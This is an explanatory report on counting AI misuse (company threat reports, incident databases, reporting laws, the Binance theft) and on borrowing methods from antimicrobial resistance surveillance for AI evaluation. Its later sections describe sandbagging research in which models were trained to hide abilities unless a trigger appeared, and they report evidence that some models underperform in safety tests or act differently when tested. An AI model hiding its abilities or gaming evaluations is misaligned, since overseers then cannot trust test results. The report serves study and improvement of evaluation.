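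The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to set common terms. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it could plausibly do so. In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items of information about an incident, most of them optional. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and label events in the news. It had about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026, but another count on the site that month was about 17,000, so the total is approximate.

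Legal reporting duties cover much less, but companies must comply with them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours once it takes effect.

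These laws target disasters. California's definition covers some cases in which a developer loses control of a model or its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A romance scam run with a chatbot falls far below those thresholds. The public doesn't see the individual reports, but California will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

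### Comparing three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported on the period from December 2025 to August 2026. Google's September edition, also called *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, came out two days before Anthropic's report, so the two are well timed for comparison.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | One long report in September | A collection in February, then reports on single campaigns | Editions in February, May and September |
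| Main evidence | Activity on Claude | Activity on ChatGPT, and what the same people did elsewhere | Activity on Gemini, break-ins investigated by Mandiant, other research |
| How it groups cases | By threat group and type of harm | By campaign | By trend, with examples |
| Users or requests examined | Not given | Not given | Not given |

We can't reliably compare the misuse of Claude and ChatGPT using the companies' reports. Anthropic's report covers a lot of hacking, while three of OpenAI's four reports from June to October deal with propaganda. Hackers may prefer Claude and propagandists ChatGPT, but it is just as possible that the two companies' investigators specialise in different things, or that OpenAI publishes propaganda cases faster because those cases involve no hacked companies to protect.

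The number of pages a report gives to a type of misuse doesn't show how common it is. Going by its table of contents, Anthropic's report devotes 40 pages to influence operations, 37 to hacking and four to scams and fraud. Yet scams were the largest group in the AI Incident Database over much of the same period. Anthropic was looking for new methods, while the database reflects what newspapers print. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would think AI scams were a minor problem.

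One Anthropic dataset comes closer to a count of misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3%, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware.

That percentage describes only the hackers Anthropic caught. Malware is probably easier to recognise than a polite email used in a fraud. If people who made malware were three times as likely to be caught as other malicious users, their true share would be about 41%. The arithmetic is the same as for patients whose doctors order a culture only after treatment has failed.

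### What is one case?

Anthropic uses a single label, GTG-50014, for several data thieves who are linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters and have their own tools. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A company could reasonably count all this activity as one group, several operations or more than 200 victims. If it counted victims, it would appear to have far more misuse than a company that counted groups.

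The AI Incident Database is also inconsistent in how it groups cases into incidents. Its *AI agent systems* lists extortion, North Korean job fraud and ransomware sales together as Incident 1201, although these were three unrelated schemes that Anthropic had disclosed at the same time. But when Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, the database gave each case its own number.

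Counts from different companies also overlap. OpenAI notes that the same people may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only one part and report it as a whole operation. The Russian group in Anthropic's report hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' phones and computers, a method Microsoft had described in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Adding Anthropic's and Microsoft's cases together could count the same campaign twice.

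Severity ratings might help, but companies rate different things. OpenAI grades influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. In October 2026 it gave a Russian campaign in Latin America a 5, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. They also used it to forge supposedly leaked documents, but people who did not know they were working for Russia apparently wrote much of the published material, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

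Anthropic tries to judge how much extra harm people caused because they had AI. This is closer to what a government wants to know, but harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same criminals working without AI. The Russian campaign could score high on OpenAI's scale and low on Anthropic's.

### The missing denominator

The number of cases a company publishes depends on at least four things:

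published cases = users × share who misuse the model × share of those detected × share published

Take two invented companies whose users are equally honest, and suppose both publish everything they find.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 500 million |
| People misusing the model (1 in 100,000) | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share detected | 20% | 2% |
| Published cases | 200 | 100 |
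| Published cases per million users | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Company A has a fifth as many people misusing its model but publishes twice as many cases. Dividing by the number of users makes the comparison worse, because Company A then looks ten times as bad. The number of users is useful only alongside the share of misuse detected, which a company can't easily know because it can't count the cases it missed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists where the company's leads come from: detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Adding staff or partners would raise the company's case count even if misuse stayed the same.

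A similar effect appears in the AI Incident Database. The 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 are 37% more than the 108 that its editor, Atherton, listed for the three months to January. Atherton had noticed fake videos around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press. Fifteen of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, including 14 of the 25 in the political group. Others had been waiting to be added, including one dated January 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

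The OECD's monitor does have a denominator, which is all the AI events in the news. Incidents have become a smaller share of these events even as they get more attention. But this share describes news coverage, and it can fall without anyone being safer, for example if companies release twice as many products and journalists cover every launch.

Open-weight models leave almost no record of this kind. Anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, so no company sees the requests, and there is no account to ban. A developer that offers only open-weight models could truthfully report no detected misuse, whatever people were doing with them. Evidence turns up only later, when investigators examine a victim's computers or a criminal's software. For example, Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* reports that a criminal tool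 called Xanthorox was advertised as running on its own private AI but combined commercial and open-source tools.

This makes trends at the large companies hard to interpret. If Anthropic bans more hackers and they move to an open model, Anthropic's count may fall the following year while the hacking continues. Stolen access also makes misuse harder to spot. One ShinyHunters operator attacked other organisations for about three weeks with an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the requests would at first have looked like that victim's ordinary business.

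### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. The next day, before Binance had explained what happened, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted an expert who took the theft as a sign of AI attacks to come.

Binance first described the attack on 3 November, and *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reported its account the same day. The attack had begun in June. A fake recruiter persuaded an engineer to download a coding test that contained malware, and the attackers also used a tampered developer tool. On 20 October they used one of Binance's own AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Nine days later they got into a service that authorises transfers and emptied the wallets.

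Two days after that account, Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees' "vibe coding", or letting an AI model write software. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) pointed out that Binance had not shown that an AI system planned or carried out the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the victim's AI was the new element, not the attacker's. "None of it required a model", Segal said of the other steps, which relied on familiar tricks such as exploiting reused passwords and overly broad permissions.

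Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in how people think about fake interviews. His description of the steps still fits Binance's account. It leaves open whether the attackers needed the two computers they reached with the AI tool, and whether they could have reached them another way.

Whether the theft counts as AI misuse depends on the rule used to classify it. OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026) describes a much smaller North Korean theft, in which hackers used AI to write messages and impersonate people. The monitor's software classified AI as central to that attack.

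| Count a crime as AI misuse if … | Binance | Zerion |
|---|---|---|
| the criminals used an AI system at any step | Yes | Yes |
| they brought AI of their own | Not on the public evidence | Yes |
| it would have failed or been much smaller without AI | Unknown, and doubtful on Segal's account | Probably, if the monitor is right |
| an AI system acted largely without human direction | Not shown | Not shown |

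The AI Incident Database lists the Binance theft as Incident 1817 and names the North Korean government as the "deployer" of the AI system, although Binance had deployed the tool and the hackers had hijacked it. The OECD's definition would probably include the theft because it allows for indirect harm. California's definition would probably exclude it because, for a theft, the law requires that a frontier model acted without meaningful human oversight, even though the loss is more than six times the state's $1 billion threshold.

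The Binance theft was more than 60,000 times as large as the Zerion theft, so any estimate of the money lost to AI-assisted crime would depend almost entirely on whether it included the Binance case.

Counting every crime that involves AI at any step is the easiest rule to apply, but the count will become less informative as more offices use AI. A count of crimes involving email would have the same problem. The third rule addresses the question that matters most for policy, but investigators often won't be able to answer it. A workable rule would classify cases by whose AI system was involved and what it did. Under that rule, Binance is a case of criminals misusing an AI system, but not evidence that AI made them better hackers. A table of AI misuse should record the two separately.

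### What companies and governments share

Governments have only begun to agree on exchanging such information. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. No public information shows what counts as an incident or whether either side has used the channel. The Binance theft, which the FBI blamed on one of China's neighbours, happened a few weeks later and would have been an obvious test of the channel.

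In November, the signatories of the Paris Call promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines, and it is too early to judge the result.

In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", and OpenAI told authorities about both of the campaigns it disclosed in October. These exchanges probably stop some attacks, since a group banned by one company can quickly open an account with another. But the companies don't publish how many alerts they send or what the recipients do with them, so outsiders can't tell how well the system works.

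AI companies have good reasons to withhold some information about misuse. To check a case properly, an outsider would need to read users' conversations, which may contain the names of victims or of people who turn out to be innocent. If a company published its detection rate for each kind of misuse, criminals would learn which kinds it tends to miss. Police may also ask a company not to discuss a case while they investigate.

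These are weak reasons to withhold totals, such as the number of accounts a company investigated in a year and the number it banned, because totals reveal nothing about any user and very little about methods. The commercial objections are probably stronger. A company that publishes a high number looks more dangerous than a rival that publishes none, and plaintiffs can quote the figure in court.

Some information never reaches the company. Segal notes that an employee who ran a fake recruiter's test on a work laptop has to admit to job hunting to report it. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He proposes that employers announce in advance that they won't punish anyone who comes forward. Until they do, he expects such reports to arrive late and incomplete.

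## Which parts of resistance surveillance could AI measurement copy?

Counts of misuse depend on who uses a company's models and how hard the company looks for misuse, and outsiders can't control either. Testing a model is closer to laboratory work, because an organiser can give ten testers the same model.

Several authors have already turned to metrology, the science of measurement. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) called for a discipline of "model metrology" whose members would agree on which techniques to trust. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that methods for assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the field to a "wild-west" of incomparable results. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) comes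 closest to laboratory medicine, because it treats evaluation as calibration against reference cases that hospitals should repeat at intervals, as they do for any clinical measuring device. The UK's national measurement institute, NPL, is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement.

These authors draw on measurement in general. The comparison with resistance surveillance below and the resulting test design are inferences from the two fields, not a published proposal.

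### A reference method

The ISO broth method gives makers of disks and machines a fixed reference to calibrate against. An AI reference method would fix the tasks, the prompt, the tools, the token limit, the software that runs the test and how it grades answers. The software alone can change a score a great deal. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on a well-known test with one program and 48.8 with another.

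The nearest thing so far is the July 2026 guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which recommends uniform grading but leaves prompts and settings open. Testers could still follow the example of disk makers by using their own set-up for the main result, running the reference procedure on the same model, and publishing both scores. The difference between them would show how much the tester's own work had added.

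An AI reference method would become outdated faster than the broth used to test bacteria. *E. coli* needs the same nutrients as it did thirty years ago. A prompt and a token limit chosen for 2024 models might be too restrictive for 2026 models, and the reference score would then understate progress.

### Control strains

Laboratories also test control strains, whose results they already know. If a control strain gives the wrong zone size, the technician looks for a bad batch of agar before reporting any patient's result. The AI counterpart would be an old open-weight model, stored as an exact copy and run beside every new model. If the old model's score shifts, something in the test has changed, such as the grader or the server.

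Researchers sometimes make a similar check. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a team that re-ran models on tasks from HELM, a public leaderboard, and got results that mostly matched the official ones.

A frozen model can't learn from answers that leak after its training ends, so those leaks can raise newer models' scores but not its own. But it is informative as a control only if it solves some tasks and fails others. A model from 2024 might fail every hard task, and then its scores wouldn't show whether the grader was wrongly rejecting correct answers to those tasks. Testers would need several controls of different strengths and would have to keep adding stronger ones.

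### Thresholds with dates

EUCAST and CLSI publish dated tables, so anyone with an old MIC can look up its category in any year's edition. Anthropic dates the changes to its thresholds, but most AI thresholds are written descriptions, so nobody can look up a score in them.

A planned exercise may show how differently evaluators make that step. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has brought together evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a plan to give them all the same finding and ask what they would decide about safeguards, deployment and release. The organisers will then work out whether any disagreements were about the evidence, who might misuse the model and how, or where the threshold lies. The Vientiane team similarly classified the same zones using two tables,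 but each zone was a number in millimetres, so the evidence was not in dispute.

A common AI table would also need a body with the authority to set it. EUCAST has that authority because national committees agreed to use its breakpoints. No AI body has a comparable mandate, and even the EU's Code of Practice lets each developer define its own risk levels.

### Raw values and a common format

A hospital that has kept its zone diameters can redraw its resistance trend after the rules for interpreting them change. In an AI test, the equivalent raw data are the transcripts. The Network asks evaluators to keep all model inputs and outputs, the grader's logs, the model version and the exact test code. With these, a later team could regrade the old answers, for example to catch replies that open with a warning and then give the harmful information, but it could not find out what a better prompt would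 have produced.

Batzner and colleagues have built a shared format and a public database for AI results. In May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 scores, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. Each record lists who ran the test and whether a high score is good or bad, and an optional file holds the answers to individual questions. Contributors can correct or retract a record but can't overwrite it. If two teams get different scores for the same model, the database keeps both.

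The database resembles GLASS more than EARS-Net because it accepts incomplete records. A rule requiring complete records would exclude many of them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and found that all three left out a few of the recommended details. The database could continue to accept incomplete records and also publish a smaller set that meets strict conditions, for use in comparisons.

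Transcripts on dangerous subjects are harder to handle. One that contains a useful answer about making a pathogen is itself a hazard, so a trusted body would have to store it privately.

### A line without consequences

An epidemiological cutoff (ECOFF) separates typical bacteria from unusual ones without considering how well treatment works. A similar cutoff for AI would identify models with unusual ability, whether or not that ability is dangerous. No one appears to be using one.

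Suppose a tester stores five open-weight models from 2024. They score between 12% and 26% on a set of harmless laboratory-planning tasks, and repeated runs of the same model differ by up to four points. The tester sets a threshold of 30%. A new model that scores 41% falls outside the reference group, so there is reason to test it further. Developers who disagree about what is dangerous could still agree on this threshold, because setting it doesn't require a theory of harm. It would also remain measurable, unlike OpenAI's baseline of the tools available in 2021, because anyone with enough computers can run the 2024 models again.

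A weakness of this idea is that AI models have no wild type. Wild-type bacteria form a natural cluster, and the ECOFF lies at its edge, but the reference group for AI would be whichever models the tester chose to store. Within a year or two, nearly every new model might be above the cutoff, and the tester would then need to publish how far above it each model was.

### Ten evaluators, one model

*Proficiency Testing*, from the Dutch measurement institute VSL, explains that a laboratory's internal audits can't detect a systematic error that develops slowly. This is why the international standard for testing laboratories requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories. The Network's joint tests also compared evaluators, but nobody knew beforehand what the models could do.

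*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a blind AI test with known answers. Sandbagging means concealing ability during a test. One team prepared five versions of an open model and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. To prove that the ability was there, those two had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one task with the trigger. A second team of three or four people had 160 working hours to find the underperformers. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models. In a later round, the team could also train the models further, and it classified two of the five correctly.

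The first team tried to make its models hard to judge, so these results don't show how well evaluators do in ordinary work. Taylor and colleagues also say that one team and ten models, including those in a practice round, are too few to estimate an error rate. But they showed that an organiser can build models with known abilities and keep the answers secret.

In a yearly exercise for ten evaluators, the organiser could take an open-weight model and invent six harmless subjects that exist nowhere else, such as the rules of a made-up programming language. It would train the model on four of them. The model would show one of these abilities only when it reasons at length, and would often refuse to show another. Three expert teams, who know how the organiser trained the model, would then measure each ability as well as they can. Their best repeatable score would become the assigned value, and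 the model would count as having the ability if that score is 50% or more.

iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), a summary of the international standard for such exercises, lists assigned values, homogeneity and stability among its subjects. Homogeneity is easier with models than with bacteria, since a digital fingerprint can confirm that all ten copies are identical. The evaluators' servers may still run them differently, which is one of the faults the exercise should catch.

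Each evaluator receives the model, a description of the six subjects and some practice questions. It files its plan in advance, a step that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes discussed after its 2024 pilot. It then gets 100 new questions on each subject. If each evaluator has 160 working hours, as Taylor's second team did, the ten evaluators will together spend about one person-year.

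In the first part of the exercise, everyone uses the organiser's prompt, settings and grading rules. This tests whether they can follow a procedure. The organiser runs the same procedure to get an assigned score and gives each evaluator a z-score:

z = (reported score − assigned score) / σ

Here σ is the spread that the organiser considers normal. Organisers of laboratory exercises commonly investigate a z-score above 3 or below −3. If the assigned score for the 2024 pilot's mathematics test had been 96.2% and σ had been one percentage point, Singapore's first result of 89.9% would have had a z-score of −6.3.

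In the second part, evaluators choose their own prompts and tools and say whether the model has each ability. A very major error is to report that it lacks an ability it has, because a developer might then release a dangerous model without safeguards. A major error is to report an ability it lacks, which costs the developer time and money and makes the next warning less believable. The results might look like these invented ones:

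| Subject | Assigned value | Correct answer | Evaluators who got it wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, easy to bring out | 85% | Has it | 0 of 10 | |
| Taught, needs long reasoning | 70% | Has it | 4 of 10 | Very major |
| Taught, model often refuses | 75% | Has it | 2 of 10 | Very major |
| Taught, close to the line | 53% | Has it | 3 of 10 | Very major |
| Not taught, partly guessable | 35% | Lacks it | 1 of 10 | Major |
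| Not taught | 5% | Lacks it | 0 of 10 | |

The evaluators gave 50 correct answers out of 60 (83%), but separate error rates are more useful. The evaluators missed the ability in 9 of the 40 cases where it was present (22.5%) and reported it in 1 of the 20 where it was absent (5%).

The logs would help explain the errors. The four evaluators who missed the second ability may have set their token limits too low. The false alarm could have come from a lenient grader or from a prompt that gave away part of the answer. Chance is enough to explain the three misses close to the line. If the model's true success rate is 53%, even a faultless evaluator with 100 questions will measure less than 50% about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 questions, that would happen about 3% of the time. The organiser should mark such cases as difficult, as the Danish team does for EARS-Net.

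Ten evaluators are too few for a league table. If four out of ten miss an ability, the true share of similar evaluators who would miss it could be from about 12% to 74%. Even so, a small exercise can reveal faults that an evaluator can fix before testing a model that matters.

Governments could use blind test results to decide which evaluators to recognise. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian law of September 2026 that lets organisations apply for state recognition if they can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Blind tests would check whether those methods work, which the documents alone can't establish. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's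 *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Fathom campaigns for independent verification and Brown sells it, but their complaint is plausible because the field has no accreditation.

The organiser would need to be able to keep information confidential and distribute models. NTI's working group couldn't do this under its present rules, because its members may share only public information. A government institute or a measurement body such as NPL would be better suited.

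### Where the comparison is weakest

Bacteria grow the same way whether or not anyone is assessing the laboratory, but a model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. The Network warns that this can happen even when the model writes nothing about being tested, and researchers can't yet measure how often it does. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of that month pointed to evidence that some models had begun to underperform in safety tests. The ten-evaluator exercise would reveal little about this, because its model conceals only what the organiser trained it to conceal. Taylor and colleagues think a model that reasoned its own way to underperforming might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the evaluators' efforts.

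EUCAST can put all its methods and breakpoints online because publication doesn't change the bacteria. Published AI test questions, however, can leak into training, and developers can use them to generate similar ones. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), therefore concludes that evaluators must hold back a large proportion of their questions. It suggests telling governments and other trusted bodies more than the public. The organiser of an exercise with a frozen model can solve this more simply by publishing every question afterwards and writing new ones for the next year.

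A deeper problem is that elicitation has no end point. An MIC test ends at the first clear well, but another week of elicitation might always bring out worse behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the worst behaviour found in a test as only a lower bound. It adds that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability.

This affects even the assigned values in the exercise. Suppose an evaluator honestly scores 80% on an ability for which the expert teams reached 70%. In a bacterial EQA, a result that far from the expected one would usually be a mistake. Here the evaluator has beaten the experts, and the organiser should raise the assigned value. Evaluators could also tie a negative result to a stated effort, as EUCAST ties an S to a stated dose. They could report, for example, "not found in 160 hours of expert work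 with a million tokens per attempt".

Ownership also limits what AI measurement can copy. A hospital doesn't need a company's permission to test a bacterium, and it can keep the isolate in a freezer for years. Kalkar and colleagues write that AI developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. Some of them work for evaluation organisations and may have an interest in making this argument, but METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic supports it. Developers also update and withdraw their models, so outsiders may be unable to repeat a disputed test. An evaluator who passes the exercise with full access and 160 hours may do much worse with a public interface and a deadline of a few days.

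The check against outcomes is the hardest part to copy. Doctors use breakpoints to choose treatments for many patients, and researchers can count how many recover. For a catastrophe threshold, there are almost no outcomes to count. If models below it never help anyone build a biological weapon, the threshold may be right, other safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. NTI says that none of the usual evaluations directly measures biological risk. To infer risk from a score, an analyst has to specify an actor, a setting and a path to harm, then show that the model removes an obstacle on that path or makes the harm worse. Cyberattack thresholds are a partial exception, because attacks are common and investigators can study what AI contributed. The evidence for some breakpoints, such as colistin's, is also poor, but bacteriologists can say which patients they would need to study.

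### Standardise now or wait?

There is a good case for waiting to set a standard. Models soon reach the top of a fixed test, which then can't distinguish between them, and a developer who knows the test can train for it. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches risk encouraging gaming or limiting innovation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to design assessments that stay valid and reproducible as a problem without consensus. An early standard could give a poor test official status, and replacing it might take years. A test named in a law could stay in use as long as the old meropenem breakpoints did in American laboratories.

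These arguments apply to fixed tasks but hardly to a reporting format, since a developer gains nothing by training a model on a rule that evaluators must state their token limits. Resistance testing has kept method and threshold separate for years. EUCAST and CLSI use the same ISO method but set their own breakpoints. AI evaluators could agree now on what to report and which logs to keep, then on how to grade, and last on thresholds, while replacing the tasks every year. Fathom wants standards to be "floors, not ceilings", which set out what an evaluation must cover and allow it to cover more.

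Evaluators would have to negotiate even a reporting format. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, people at the Network's 2025 meeting in San Diego agreed that templates could be useful but did not agree on how flexible they should be. A form that suits a multiple-choice chemistry test will not suit an AI assistant in a car. A short compulsory section listing the model version, settings, budget, grader and uncertainty would cover both, and evaluators could add whatever else their test needed.

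A threshold still depends partly on the test method, though, as laboratories find when they use a breakpoint with a different method from the one it was set for. If a developer decides to add safeguards at a score of 60% and a tester then makes the tasks harder, a model has to be more capable to reach 60%. Bacteriologists handle a change of method by testing the same strains with both methods and calibrating one against the other.

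AI testers could do the same with stored models. Suppose four models score 20%, 35%, 50% and 60% on the old tasks, and 8%, 18%, 30% and 39% on the new ones. The old threshold of 60% then corresponds to about 39%. The conversion is valid only if both sets of tasks measure the same ability, and NTI says good reporting alone can't establish that. Someone must also have kept the models, and only the developer can do that for a closed model.
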